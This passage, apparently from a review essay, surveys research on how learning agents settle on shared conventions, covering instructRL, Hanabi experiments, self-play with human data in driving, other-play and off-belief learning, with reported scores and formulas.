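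The method needs both reward and the prior. Reward alone can't determine which code the players use, because Q-learning treats the word "3" and ball 3 as unrelated table entries. The prior alone can't determine when to quit, because it favours ball 3 whenever Alice says 3, even if that ball has already been put back with a value of −1. Hu and Sadigh say that a model of GPT-J's size can't figure out when to quit, but their prompt hardly tests this, since it contains only Alice's latest number and an instruction that doesn't mention quitting.

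A preference for particular actions also differs from a general push towards randomness, which many learning methods use. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination between language models, finds that a two-by-two coordination game has three equilibria when this push has a low weight and only one when the weight is above about 0.26. However, the players randomise more as the weight rises. In Say-Select, the instruction can pick out a code without making Bob's final strategy random.

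With the instruction, all ten training runs ended in the same strategy for Bob:

| Alice's previous number | She now says 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | quit | ball 2 | ball 3 | ball 4 | ball 5 |
| **2** | ball 1 | quit | ball 3 | ball 4 | ball 5 |
| **3** | ball 1 | ball 2 | quit | ball 4 | ball 5 |
| **4** | ball 1 | ball 2 | ball 3 | quit | ball 5 |
| **5** | ball 1 | ball 2 | ball 3 | ball 4 | quit |

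Hu and Sadigh also print two tables from runs without the instruction. The strategies in them differ, and neither follows the matching rule, but both earn the maximum in self-play. The instructed strategy is also optimal, so neither player would gain by leaving it if the bonus disappeared. This makes the game a clear case of equilibrium selection. People would very plausibly find the instructed Bob easier to play with, but the paper doesn't test this in Say-Select.

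### Colour and rank conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so they use a limited supply of colour and rank hints to tell each other which cards to play. Experienced players often let colour hints mean "play this card" and rank hints mean "save this card", but the opposite convention is equally reasonable. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. The colour version tells the agent to play cards whose colour its partner has just named, and otherwise allows it to give a colour hint itself. The rank version swaps "colour" and "rank".

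GPT-3.5 answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 3,852 combinations of the partner's last move and a possible reply. The prior favours the actions that received a yes. In instructQ, the Q-learning version, these actions each start with an advantage of 0.15 points, in a game where each correctly played card is worth one point. The advantage halves at regular intervals and is below 0.01 by the end of training. A second version, instructPPO, uses another learning algorithm and penalises strategies for deviating from the prior.

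This small advantage was enough to produce different conventions. Plain Q-learning agents used both kinds of hint to point out playable cards, whereas the instructed agents relied heavily on the kind named in their instruction. Their self-play scores were similar, with plain Q-learning averaging 23.96 out of 25, the colour agent 23.78 and the rank agent 23.92. The method also worked well despite mistakes by the language model. With a simpler instruction, about 3 per cent of the model's answers were wrong, but agents trained with that instruction and paired with the original agents scored only 0.05 to 0.06 points less than pairs of original agents.

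Hanabi is a weaker test of the multiplicity problem than Say-Select, however, because all the agents started from the same trained strategy, which had no conventions and used both kinds of hint. As a result, plain Q-learning agents from different runs scored 23.77 together, almost as much as in self-play. Here the instruction moved agents to a convention that a person had asked for from one they would have reached anyway, rather than from an arbitrary one.

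The instruction also covers only part of the convention. The language model saw only the partner's last move, and all five rank hints had the same description. The agents had to learn the rest from reward, including a habit of concentrating on the newest card, which neither instruction mentions. Human conventions can be much harder to summarise. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, describe those of an online Hanabi community as a collection of techniques that players combine and adapt within a single game. Hu and Sadigh acknowledge that some actions, such as setting the joint angles of a robot arm, can barely be described in words.

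### What ten players gained from knowing the instruction

Ten people each played with three agents in random order. One was the plain Q-learning agent. The other two were the colour and rank agents, and participants read the instruction for only one of them.

| Partner | Mean score ± standard error | Games lost | Mean of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
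| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

A pair that makes three wrong plays loses the game and scores 0. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that games that weren't lost went about equally well in every condition. Knowing the instruction seems mainly to have prevented the misunderstandings that end a game early.

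The instructed strategy brought no measurable benefit by itself. With the instruction hidden, people scored 2 points less than with plain Q-learning, a difference well within the margin of error. Showing the instruction raised the mean score by 10.9 points. The size of this gain is uncertain with only ten games per condition, but it's about 2.8 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent. Participants gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7 to the statement that the instruction helped them work with the agent.

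The experiment lacks a fourth condition, in which people read a description of the plain Q-learning agent. That description would have been easy to write, because a hint of either kind usually means "play", especially if it points to your newest card. If it had helped people as much as the instructRL description did, the gain would come from telling people the convention, whatever training produced it. If it had helped less, some of the gain would come from instructRL producing a strategy that a sentence can describe well. I suspect both matter, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

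The result also shows only a limited amount about selection, because the agents never adapted to the players. The players read a sentence and changed how they interpreted hints, and presumably how they gave them. In this respect the instruction worked like the pre-policy in the household game, except that real people had to understand it and act on it.

### Partners that do better without an explanation

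Other studies suggest that a partner's strategy alone can make a large difference. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed recorded Hanabi games between people and three rule-based agents. The original experimenters had assigned one of the agents at random for each game. Two of the agents choose hints by reasoning about what they want the person to do, and the third, Outer, does not. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, people's plays should have failed 38 to 41 per cent of the time with each agent. They actually failed 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer and as little as 14.4 per cent of the time with the others. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but the difference between Outer and the other agents also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared games by the same person.

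*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the explanation into the agent's prompt and does not try to change the person's behaviour. In its game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing. The first to cross gets a bonus, players lose points for changing speed, and both lose heavily in a collision. Either can go first, so the players have to settle on an order. From 3,456 interactions between people, the researchers derived three principles: make the outcome predictable early, yield when the other side claims priority and claim priority when the other side yields, and respect the advantage of whoever is better placed. They wrote these into a language model's prompt and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions.

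In live games with people, this network and its partners earned a total score 43 per cent higher than human pairs had in the earlier sessions, and 12 per cent higher than with a prompt that simply put safety first. The third principle matters most for equilibrium selection. Pairs of identical agents scored lower without it because they had no rule for deciding which of them should yield.

The instructions probably had such different effects in Hanabi and at the crossing because people at a crossing already expect the better-placed side to go first. They can coordinate with an agent that follows this rule without being told about it. A Hanabi player has no comparable way to guess whether a new partner uses colour or rank.

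### When the wording leaves the code open

A language model's sense of what is natural can't always replace an explicit instruction. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, which loses nothing, or let Bob see the animal, which loses 5. If Bob is going to guess, the light is better only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that he'll read it correctly. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each justified its code as the usual or natural one.

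Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short definition, which included an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents switched to showing the animal, which guarantees a reward of 5. Telling them that "on" means cat would have earned 10, but that instruction would only have helped in this game, and the researchers wanted a principle that independent developers could agree on before knowing the task.

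Words can also favour a worse equilibrium. In one small signalling game, programs written by language models coordinated almost perfectly because they matched alphabetical order to numerical order. In a variant where the single best code reverses that order, some programs followed the alphabet anyway and scores fell. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. In instructRL, giving the language model's preference a small weight offers some protection, because the learned rewards can override a preference for a clearly worse code.

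### Changing the instruction after training

A person who wants a different convention from instructRL needs a newly trained agent. Hu and Sadigh tried a shortcut, adding the bonus to a finished Q-learning agent. Its score with the rank agent rose only from 21.13 to 21.30, and with the colour agent from 21.86 to 22.04, while its self-play score fell as the weight grew. A likely reason is that the agent's reward estimates still assumed a partner who followed the old convention. (*Select-to-Act* (2026) describes instructRL as relying heavily on real human interactions, but a person only writes the instruction before training begins.)

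In *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining by preparing a strategy for each of several possible intentions. When a teammate describes a goal, a language model assigns each intention a probability based on how well it fits the description. The agent then updates these probabilities as it watches the teammate. If the description gives two intentions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the teammate's moves are three times as likely under the second, the probability of the first drops to about 0.57. Once the agent is confident enough in one intention, it switches to the matching strategy.

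In Overcooked, this agent scored 43.9 without any description, 45.4 with a vague one and 49.2 with a precise one. Earlier methods scored between 36.5 and 39.3, so much of the agent's lead didn't depend on language. The tests used simulated teammates, and the agent can only choose among intentions its designers prepared for.

In *Adaptive Command* (2025), people direct an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II while they play. Novices and intermediate players rated the agent's ability to follow instructions highly, but experts rated it lower. *ICCO* (2025) trains a coordinator for several robots to adjust instructions that conflict with the task.

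When nobody knows in advance which convention a partner will use, language can instead help create varied training partners. *PopGen* (2026) has a language model describe many ways of behaving and turns each description into a program. An agent trains with these programs as partners, which prepares it for several conventions without selecting one.

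## Traffic, communication and stag hunt games with samples of existing behaviour

InstructRL needs someone to state the convention in words. Groups often follow conventions that nobody has written down, but an observer can record their behaviour. *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a small number of such recordings to guide self-play, in a method called observationally augmented self-play. The paper is an early version of their 2019 paper on conventions.

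### Why neither copying nor self-play is enough

An agent trains in a simulator and then joins a group that already follows one convention. It can learn the task's rules and rewards in advance, but it can't practise with the group. It has only a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what a group member did in it.

Behavioural cloning, which copies the recordings, usually fails when the dataset is small. The agent has to guess in every situation that the recordings don't cover, and a wrong guess can lead to situations that are even less familiar. Self-play, by contrast, offers unlimited practice, so the agent learns to drive well, but on the left in some runs and on the right in others.

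In combination, the recordings have much less to teach. They don't have to show the agent how to drive, only which equilibrium the group plays. In the corridor game, a single recording of someone keeping left is enough. In principle, designers could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the recordings most probable, but long tasks have far too many. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore add the recordings to the training objective. Each agent $i$ tries to maximise

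$$J_i + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_i(a_k \mid s_k).$$

The first term, $J_i$, is the usual policy gradient objective, which favours strategies that earn more against the other agents' current strategies. The second term uses $n$ recordings of agent $i$'s role, each with a situation $s_k$ and an action $a_k$, and is higher when the agent's strategy $\pi_i$ gives the recorded actions a high probability. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments.

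### A larger basin, and equilibria that shouldn't exist

The 2019 version adds a theorem about a simplified form of learning, in which agents repeatedly switch to best responses and the recordings affect only their starting behaviour. The theorem covers games with strategic complements, where an agent's best response moves closer to a convention, or at least no further away, when the other agents move closer to it. The stag hunt is an example, since joint work becomes more attractive as the partner becomes more likely to join in. In these games, recordings of a convention enlarge its basin of attraction, because they move the starting point closer to the convention and every later best response is then at least as close as it would have been without them.

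Suppose five agents each choose A or B, earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice, and switch only if they gain by it. The initial majority then spreads to everyone, so 16 of the 32 possible starting points lead to A. If a recording makes one agent start with A, only two of the other four need to start with A, and 22 of the 32 starting points lead to A. With recordings of two agents, 28 starting points lead to A, and with recordings of three, all of them do.

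The condition can fail when following part of a convention is worse than following none of it. A driver who switches to driving on the left but still looks the wrong way at junctions may be more dangerous than one who changes nothing. Recordings of lane position alone could then make the group's convention harder to reach.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) also point out, in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, that the theorem's argument holds when the recordings only set the starting point, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich apply them throughout training. Constant pressure to match the recordings can create new equilibria, as Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge. In the matching game above, suppose one agent receives such a large bonus for matching a recorded A that it never chooses B. The other four can settle on B, because each earns 3 with B and would earn only 1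 with A. Without the bonus, the lone agent would gain 4 by switching to B.

To fix this, they reduce $\lambda$ to zero by the end of training. In this example, though, the lone agent would then switch to B, and all five would end up with the wrong convention. Reducing the weight can ensure that training ends in an equilibrium of the original game, but not that this is the group's equilibrium. In their experiments, a fixed weight and a falling one gave similar results.

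### Joining drivers, speakers and hunters

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid towards goals that change whenever an agent reaches one. Each agent knows where its own goal is and sees only the agents nearby. An agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. The collision penalty was phased in over the first half of training, because otherwise agents could get stuck never moving. Driving on the left and driving on the right both emerged as conventions across 20 training runs. Agents scored much lower when they joined nine others that drove on the opposite side.

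In the main test, an agent trained with recordings joined nine drivers who had already settled on a side. Even a relatively small dataset guided it to the correct convention, but behavioural cloning with the same small datasets didn't produce a good driver.

The communication task has many more conventions. A speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who must move there. Both do better the closer the listener gets. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Agents from separate runs did poorly when paired together.

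The speaker's strategy is little more than a list of three symbols, so three recordings, one for each landmark, reveal all of it, and cloning was sufficient. The listener must also steer from wherever it is, and cloned listeners with fewer than 1,024 observations scored too low to appear on the graph. The combined method did well with what Lerer and Peysakhovich call a relatively small number of observations, although they don't give a threshold.

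Their stag hunt takes place on an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 to the agent that reaches it. The stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it at the same time, and nothing otherwise. Agents trained by self-play didn't learn to hunt together in any of 40 replicates. To get agents that hunt, the researchers trained some with different rewards, making plants worth nothing and giving a reward of 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. They recorded these hunters and used the recordings to help train new agents with the original rewards. With a moderate amount of recorded data, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they earned almost as much with a hunter as two hunters earned together. They also earned more than pairs that had trained together without recordings, because those pairs had learned to go for the plants.

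The same objective would favour gathering plants if the recordings came from gatherers. It helps an agent fit into a group, but it can't help the agent recognise when the group is stuck in a worse equilibrium.

These groups were all trained agents, which probably follow their conventions more consistently than people do. The method also assumes that the group plays an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the rewards pull the agent away from the recorded behaviour. The hunters may violate this assumption slightly. They learned when plants were worthless, so they had no reason to pick one up on the way to the stag, although doing so would sometimes have increased their reward in the original game. The method still worked, but a human group could be much further from equilibrium. If half its members keep left and half keep right, the recordings don't identify a single convention.

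### Actions without the situations behind them

Recordings that pair a driver's actions with the situations that led to them can be hard to collect because an observer rarely knows everything the driver took into account. Tucker and colleagues reduce the need for this paired data with adversarial self-play, which adds unpaired data, meaning recorded actions without their situations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the recorded ones, and the agent learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones. The training loss has one term for self-play, one for the paired data and one for the discriminator.

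In the communication task, unpaired data would reveal which three symbols a group uses but not what they mean, reducing the 6,840 possible codes to 3! = 6. One paired example would then leave two codes, and a second would identify the group's code. Paired data alone would require three examples.

Tucker and colleagues give a general formula. If a strategy assigns one of $A$ actions to each of $S$ equally likely situations, there are $A^S$ possible strategies. Knowing how often the group takes each action reduces this number to

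$$\frac{S!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_A!},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of situations that call for action $k$. With six situations and two actions, 64 strategies shrink to 20 if the actions are equally common, and to 6 if one action is right in five situations out of six. Unpaired data therefore help most when the group uses some actions much more than others.

The experiments covered three tasks, again with trained networks as partners. In the first, a speaker guides a partner to a fixed target with 128-number messages. With 4,096 unpaired messages and two to four paired examples, agents trained with the new method worked better with existing partners than agents trained by cloning or observationally augmented self-play. With one paired example or none, the meaning of the messages remained ambiguous. The same ambiguity arose in the second task, where a network had to learn another network's code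 for handwritten digits. Unpaired data gave the new code the right overall shape but matched it to the wrong digits, and eight paired examples corrected this. The method also had an advantage with few paired examples in the third task, where three agents must each pull the correct lever. In every task, at some dataset sizes, it matched the other methods' results with half as much paired data. However, too small an unpaired dataset can worsen performance, because the discriminator then pushes the agent to repeat the few actions in it.

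The method may not suit the motivating example of a French driver adapting to English roads. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, drivers probably move in each of the four directions about equally often, whichever side of the road they use. It would then be hard to infer the side from a list of moves without positions. None of the three tasks involves traffic, so the experiments don't test this.

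### Half an hour of human driving

More recent driving studies use recordings of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a network to imitate a small sample of drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They freeze this network, which they call the anchor, and then train a new agent in self-play. The agent gains 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Its training loss also includes a penalty for straying from the anchor:

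$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The second measures how much the agent's action probabilities $\pi_\theta$ differ from the anchor's, $\tau$, averaged over the observations $o$ that the agent encounters. In observationally augmented self-play, the recordings apply directly only to the situations they contain, whereas the anchor provides a prediction for every situation, including unrecorded ones.

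In testing, each agent drove through 10,000 new scenarios, surrounded by traffic that replayed recorded human journeys. An agent succeeded if it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human data | Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
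| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour was 23.3 per cent for agents without an anchor and 2.0 per cent for agents with one. Overall success hardly changed because the agents left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose and success fell. Extra recordings can't hurt under the conditions of the 2019 theorem, where they affect only the starting point, but here a poor imitation keeps influencing the agent during training.

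The anchor seems to slow agents down as well as steer them towards a human convention, so some of the improvement probably isn't due to equilibrium selection. Agents with an anchor took 64 steps on average to finish a scenario, compared with 38 without one. Later rewards count for less, so an agent that could safely arrive sooner would gain by speeding up.

The replayed cars can't react to the agent, so the test doesn't show how people would respond. Agents trained against replayed traffic had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenarios with that traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove with copies of themselves. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the rate for anchored self-play agents rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. *SPACeR* (2025) also uses an anchor, but Cornelisse and colleagues note that this anchor learned from the full Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenarios. *SPACeR*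 therefore doesn't show how little human data is enough.

### When the map reveals the convention

Human recordings can also come from a place with a different convention from the one the agent needs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) moved agents from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. An agent that imitated Boston drivers reached its goal in 42 per cent of the Singapore scenarios. In one of them, two cars drifted to their right and collided head-on. Training the agent in self-play on Singapore maps, with the Boston imitator as an anchor, raised the success rate to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which stage of training was selected.

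The agent didn't need recordings from Singapore because the maps include the direction of traffic. A "keep left" sign would have the same effect in the corridor game. Agents trained on the Singapore maps without human data reached their goals about 99 per cent of the time, but their driving was less realistic. The Boston recordings therefore mainly taught the agent a human style of driving. Agents from separate training runs also performed as well with each other as with copies of themselves, so there was no evidence of conflicting conventions.

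Driving on the other side of the road explains little of the original failure. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic kept right, the Boston imitator's success rate rose only from 42.3 to 44.0 per cent. On the original maps, it left the road in 36 per cent of its drives and had a collision in only 3.9 per cent. As in Overcooked, most of the apparent clash of conventions may come from unfamiliar situations. Maps also don't show local customs, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent would presumably still need recordings to learn them.

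### Small samples of Hanabi

Small human datasets have been less effective in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games averaging 65 moves, or about 120,000 moves in total, compared with 18,000 observations in thirty minutes of driving recorded ten times per second. They tested agents with human proxies trained on a larger collection of 101,096 games.

| Training method | Human games used | Mean score out of 25 |
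|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 or fewer | 2.12 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Self-play with an imitation anchor | 1,858 or fewer | 12.76 |
| Best response to a cloned player | 1,858 or fewer | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |

The anchor improved on self-play by only 2.6 points. The proxies came from the same kind of training on the full collection and averaged 22.76 when playing with copies of themselves, so the approach can produce strong play with enough data. The result may differ from driving because each convention appears less often in Hanabi. A few seconds of traffic can show which side people use and how much distance they keep, while a Hanabi convention may apply only to a rare combination of hints and cards.

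Learning a best response to a cloned player worked much better with two players, but with three it scored 11.89, below the anchored agent's 14.03. The best two-player result came from off-belief learning, a method for zero-shot coordination that uses no human recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't yet use small human datasets effectively, which is fair for Hanabi but too broad for driving.

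## The lever game and Hanabi, where arbitrary conventions are removed

Off-belief learning tries to stop agents from inventing arbitrary conventions, so that a new partner has less to guess. Hu and colleagues use a game about levers to introduce other-play, an older method with the same aim.

### A lever that pays less but works every time

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point, and otherwise they earn nothing. When all ten levers are alike, they can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that matching on it earns only 0.9 points. Each lever still has its own equilibrium, but the one at the changed lever now earns the fewest points.

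Self-play maximises the pair's reward, so it settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever with probability 9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Two agents that both choose the lever that pays 0.9 earn that amount every time. Over 30 training runs with each method, self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

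The odd lever works because the players can identify it without labels, and its exact payoff hardly matters. For strangers it would be the better choice even at 0.12, which is still more than the 1/9 expected from guessing among the other levers. But people looking at a row of levers can label them by position, such as "the leftmost one". If every partner pulls either the leftmost lever or the odd one, the leftmost is the better choice when more than 47 per cent of partners pull it. Hu and colleagues exclude such clues by assumption.

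### Relabelling the game during training

Other-play relies on symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ relabels the situations, actions and observations of a game without changing its rewards or the way it unfolds. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, other-play looks for the pair of strategies

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $J$ is the reward and every symmetry is equally likely. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, with no relabelling. In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers but must leave the odd one in place. If both strategies say "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often, and the pair earns 1/9. If both say "pull the odd lever", relabelling changes nothing and the pair earns 0.9. To train agents this way, the program shows each of them its own randomly relabelled version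 of the game in every episode.

Hu and colleagues prove that if designers can't use labels and all of them adopt other-play, none gains by switching to another learning rule, and no other stable choice of learning rules earns more. The result assumes that the partner's designers also chose other-play, but a human partner has made no such choice.

The designers must also know the symmetries and supply them to the program. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They avoid this problem by training a series of agents simultaneously, each responding to the one a level below. Another solution is to learn the symmetries, as in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), which also covers equivalences beyond relabelling. In Hanabi, transforming trained strategies by 11 learned symmetries lowered their other-play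 score only from 23.59 to 23.34.

Even when the symmetries are known, other-play works only if one option stands out. In the corridor game from the first section, left and right are mirror images, so every strategy earns an average of 5 against a randomly relabelled partner, and other-play gives no basis for choosing a side.

### What a hint can mean in Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. Together they build a stack in each colour, from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place.

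On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Most studies set the score to zero when the third life is lost, though some let the players keep their points.

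Identifying a card completely often takes two hints, and the pair has too few hints to do this for every card, so players try to convey more with each one. A "green" hint always identifies the partner's green cards. If the pair has agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card". Less natural codes work just as well between agents that trained together. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means "play your leftmost card". Hu and colleagues found an agent that named one of the colours to mean "discard your first card", while another agent read the same hint as "play your second card".

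Symmetry makes such misunderstandings more likely. Hayler and colleagues also used Tiny Hanabi, a toy game in which two players each receive a random card and share a reward that depends on both cards and both moves. They made its payoffs symmetric to create a coordination problem.

### Which conventions other-play removes

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 possible relabellings. The ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2. Other-play therefore prevents agents from giving "blue" a secret meaning that "red" lacks, but they can still give one to "4" or to colour hints as a whole. For example, one agent trained with other-play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

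Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. The "card prediction" agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
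| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone improved cross-play slightly more than other-play did, although it does not use symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints. Adding other-play to card prediction raised the cross-play score by another 4.4 points.

They also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Participants knew nothing about how either agent worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points from lost games. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of 20 decks and tied on 2.

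An agent can score well in cross-play and still play badly with people. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but most people couldn't finish a game with it. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from other-play, because Hu and colleagues downloaded the self-play agent instead of training a matching one.

### Off-belief learning, level by level

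A convention works only if the partner infers something from a move beyond its literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control these inferences directly. Their agents interpret every past move as if a fixed strategy $\pi_0$ had made it, and they choose their own moves on the assumption that everyone will follow the new strategy $\pi_1$ from then on. The value of a situation is

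$$\sum_{\tau} b_0(\tau \mid \tau^i)\; V_1(\tau).$$

Here $\tau^i$ is everything player $i$ has seen, and the sum is over every full history $\tau$, including hidden cards, that is consistent with it. The belief $b_0$ is the probability of each history if $\pi_0$ had made the past moves, and $V_1$ is the reward still to come under $\pi_1$.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the first level with an earlier version of the cat-and-dog game, in which the players can also quit, Alice for a reward of 1 and Bob for 0.5. A level 1 Bob assumes Alice chose the light at random, so he still considers both animals equally likely after seeing it. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he quits. Alice can predict that using the light would earn her only 0.5, while quitting would earn 1 and showing the animal would earn 10 − 5 = 5, so she shows it. In all ten training runs, agents learned this solution and also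 earned 5 with partners from other runs. Self-play agents used the light, gaining 10 with about half of their partners and losing 10 with the rest.

In Hanabi, the levels build on each other as follows:

1. Level 1 treats past moves as random. A random player names green equally often whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint says only that the card is green. Level 1 still plans useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the literal information. It knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays.
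2. Level 2 treats past moves as those of level 1, which tends to point at useful cards. Suppose a green card has a 40 per cent chance of being playable, and a level 1 partner would name its colour 60 per cent of the time if it is playable and 20 per cent if it isn't. The hint then raises the chance to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or two thirds. A level 1 player would have stayed at 40 per cent.
3. Level 3 interprets moves as those of level 2, and each later level does the same with the level below it.

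Each level needs a network, trained on games played by the level below, that predicts the hidden cards. At every turn, the program draws a plausible hand from these predictions, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and learns from the result.

Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution if agents choose their moves with a small, fixed amount of randomness. How agents interpret past moves is fixed in advance, so the program could in theory find the best moves by working backwards from the end of the game. Training only approximates this. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to give different results at the higher levels because some situations came up too rarely. Alice using the light is probably one of these situations, since at level 1 she has almost no reason to do it.

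In Hanabi, the levels stayed compatible. The last column gives scores with a clone that imitates recorded human play.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents can therefore score nearly 21 points with literal information alone. The other three points come from conventions that the higher levels add, which are much the same across separate runs and favour colour. Level 4 scored 21.78 with an agent that uses colour hints to mean "play" and only 14.46 with one that uses rank hints. Other-play agents consistently settled on rank, and scored 22.81 with the rank agent and 4.05 with the colour agent. The two methods therefore produced opposite conventions,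 although both aim to prevent arbitrary ones. With Hu and Sadigh's instructions, a person chooses the convention.

Off-belief learning would also do badly in the lever game. The 2021 paper handles simultaneous moves by having the players move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player. The second player assumes that the first chose at random among all ten levers, so a lever that pays 1 has an expected payoff of 0.1 and the odd lever has one of 0.09. The second player therefore picks one of the nine better levers at random. The first player anticipates this and does the same, so they match one time in nine. Ordering the moves produces a unique strategy, and Hu and colleagues state that it solves the equilibrium selection problem, but in this game that strategy earns 0.11 on average, compared with 0.9 for other-play.

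### Measuring conventions by the plays that should have failed

A low cross-play score suggests that agents follow different conventions without showing what they are. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for the conventions themselves, using a measure that Fukushima and colleagues had introduced a month earlier. For every card someone plays, a program calculates the probability that it won't fit, based only on the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one:

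$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability for play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it didn't.

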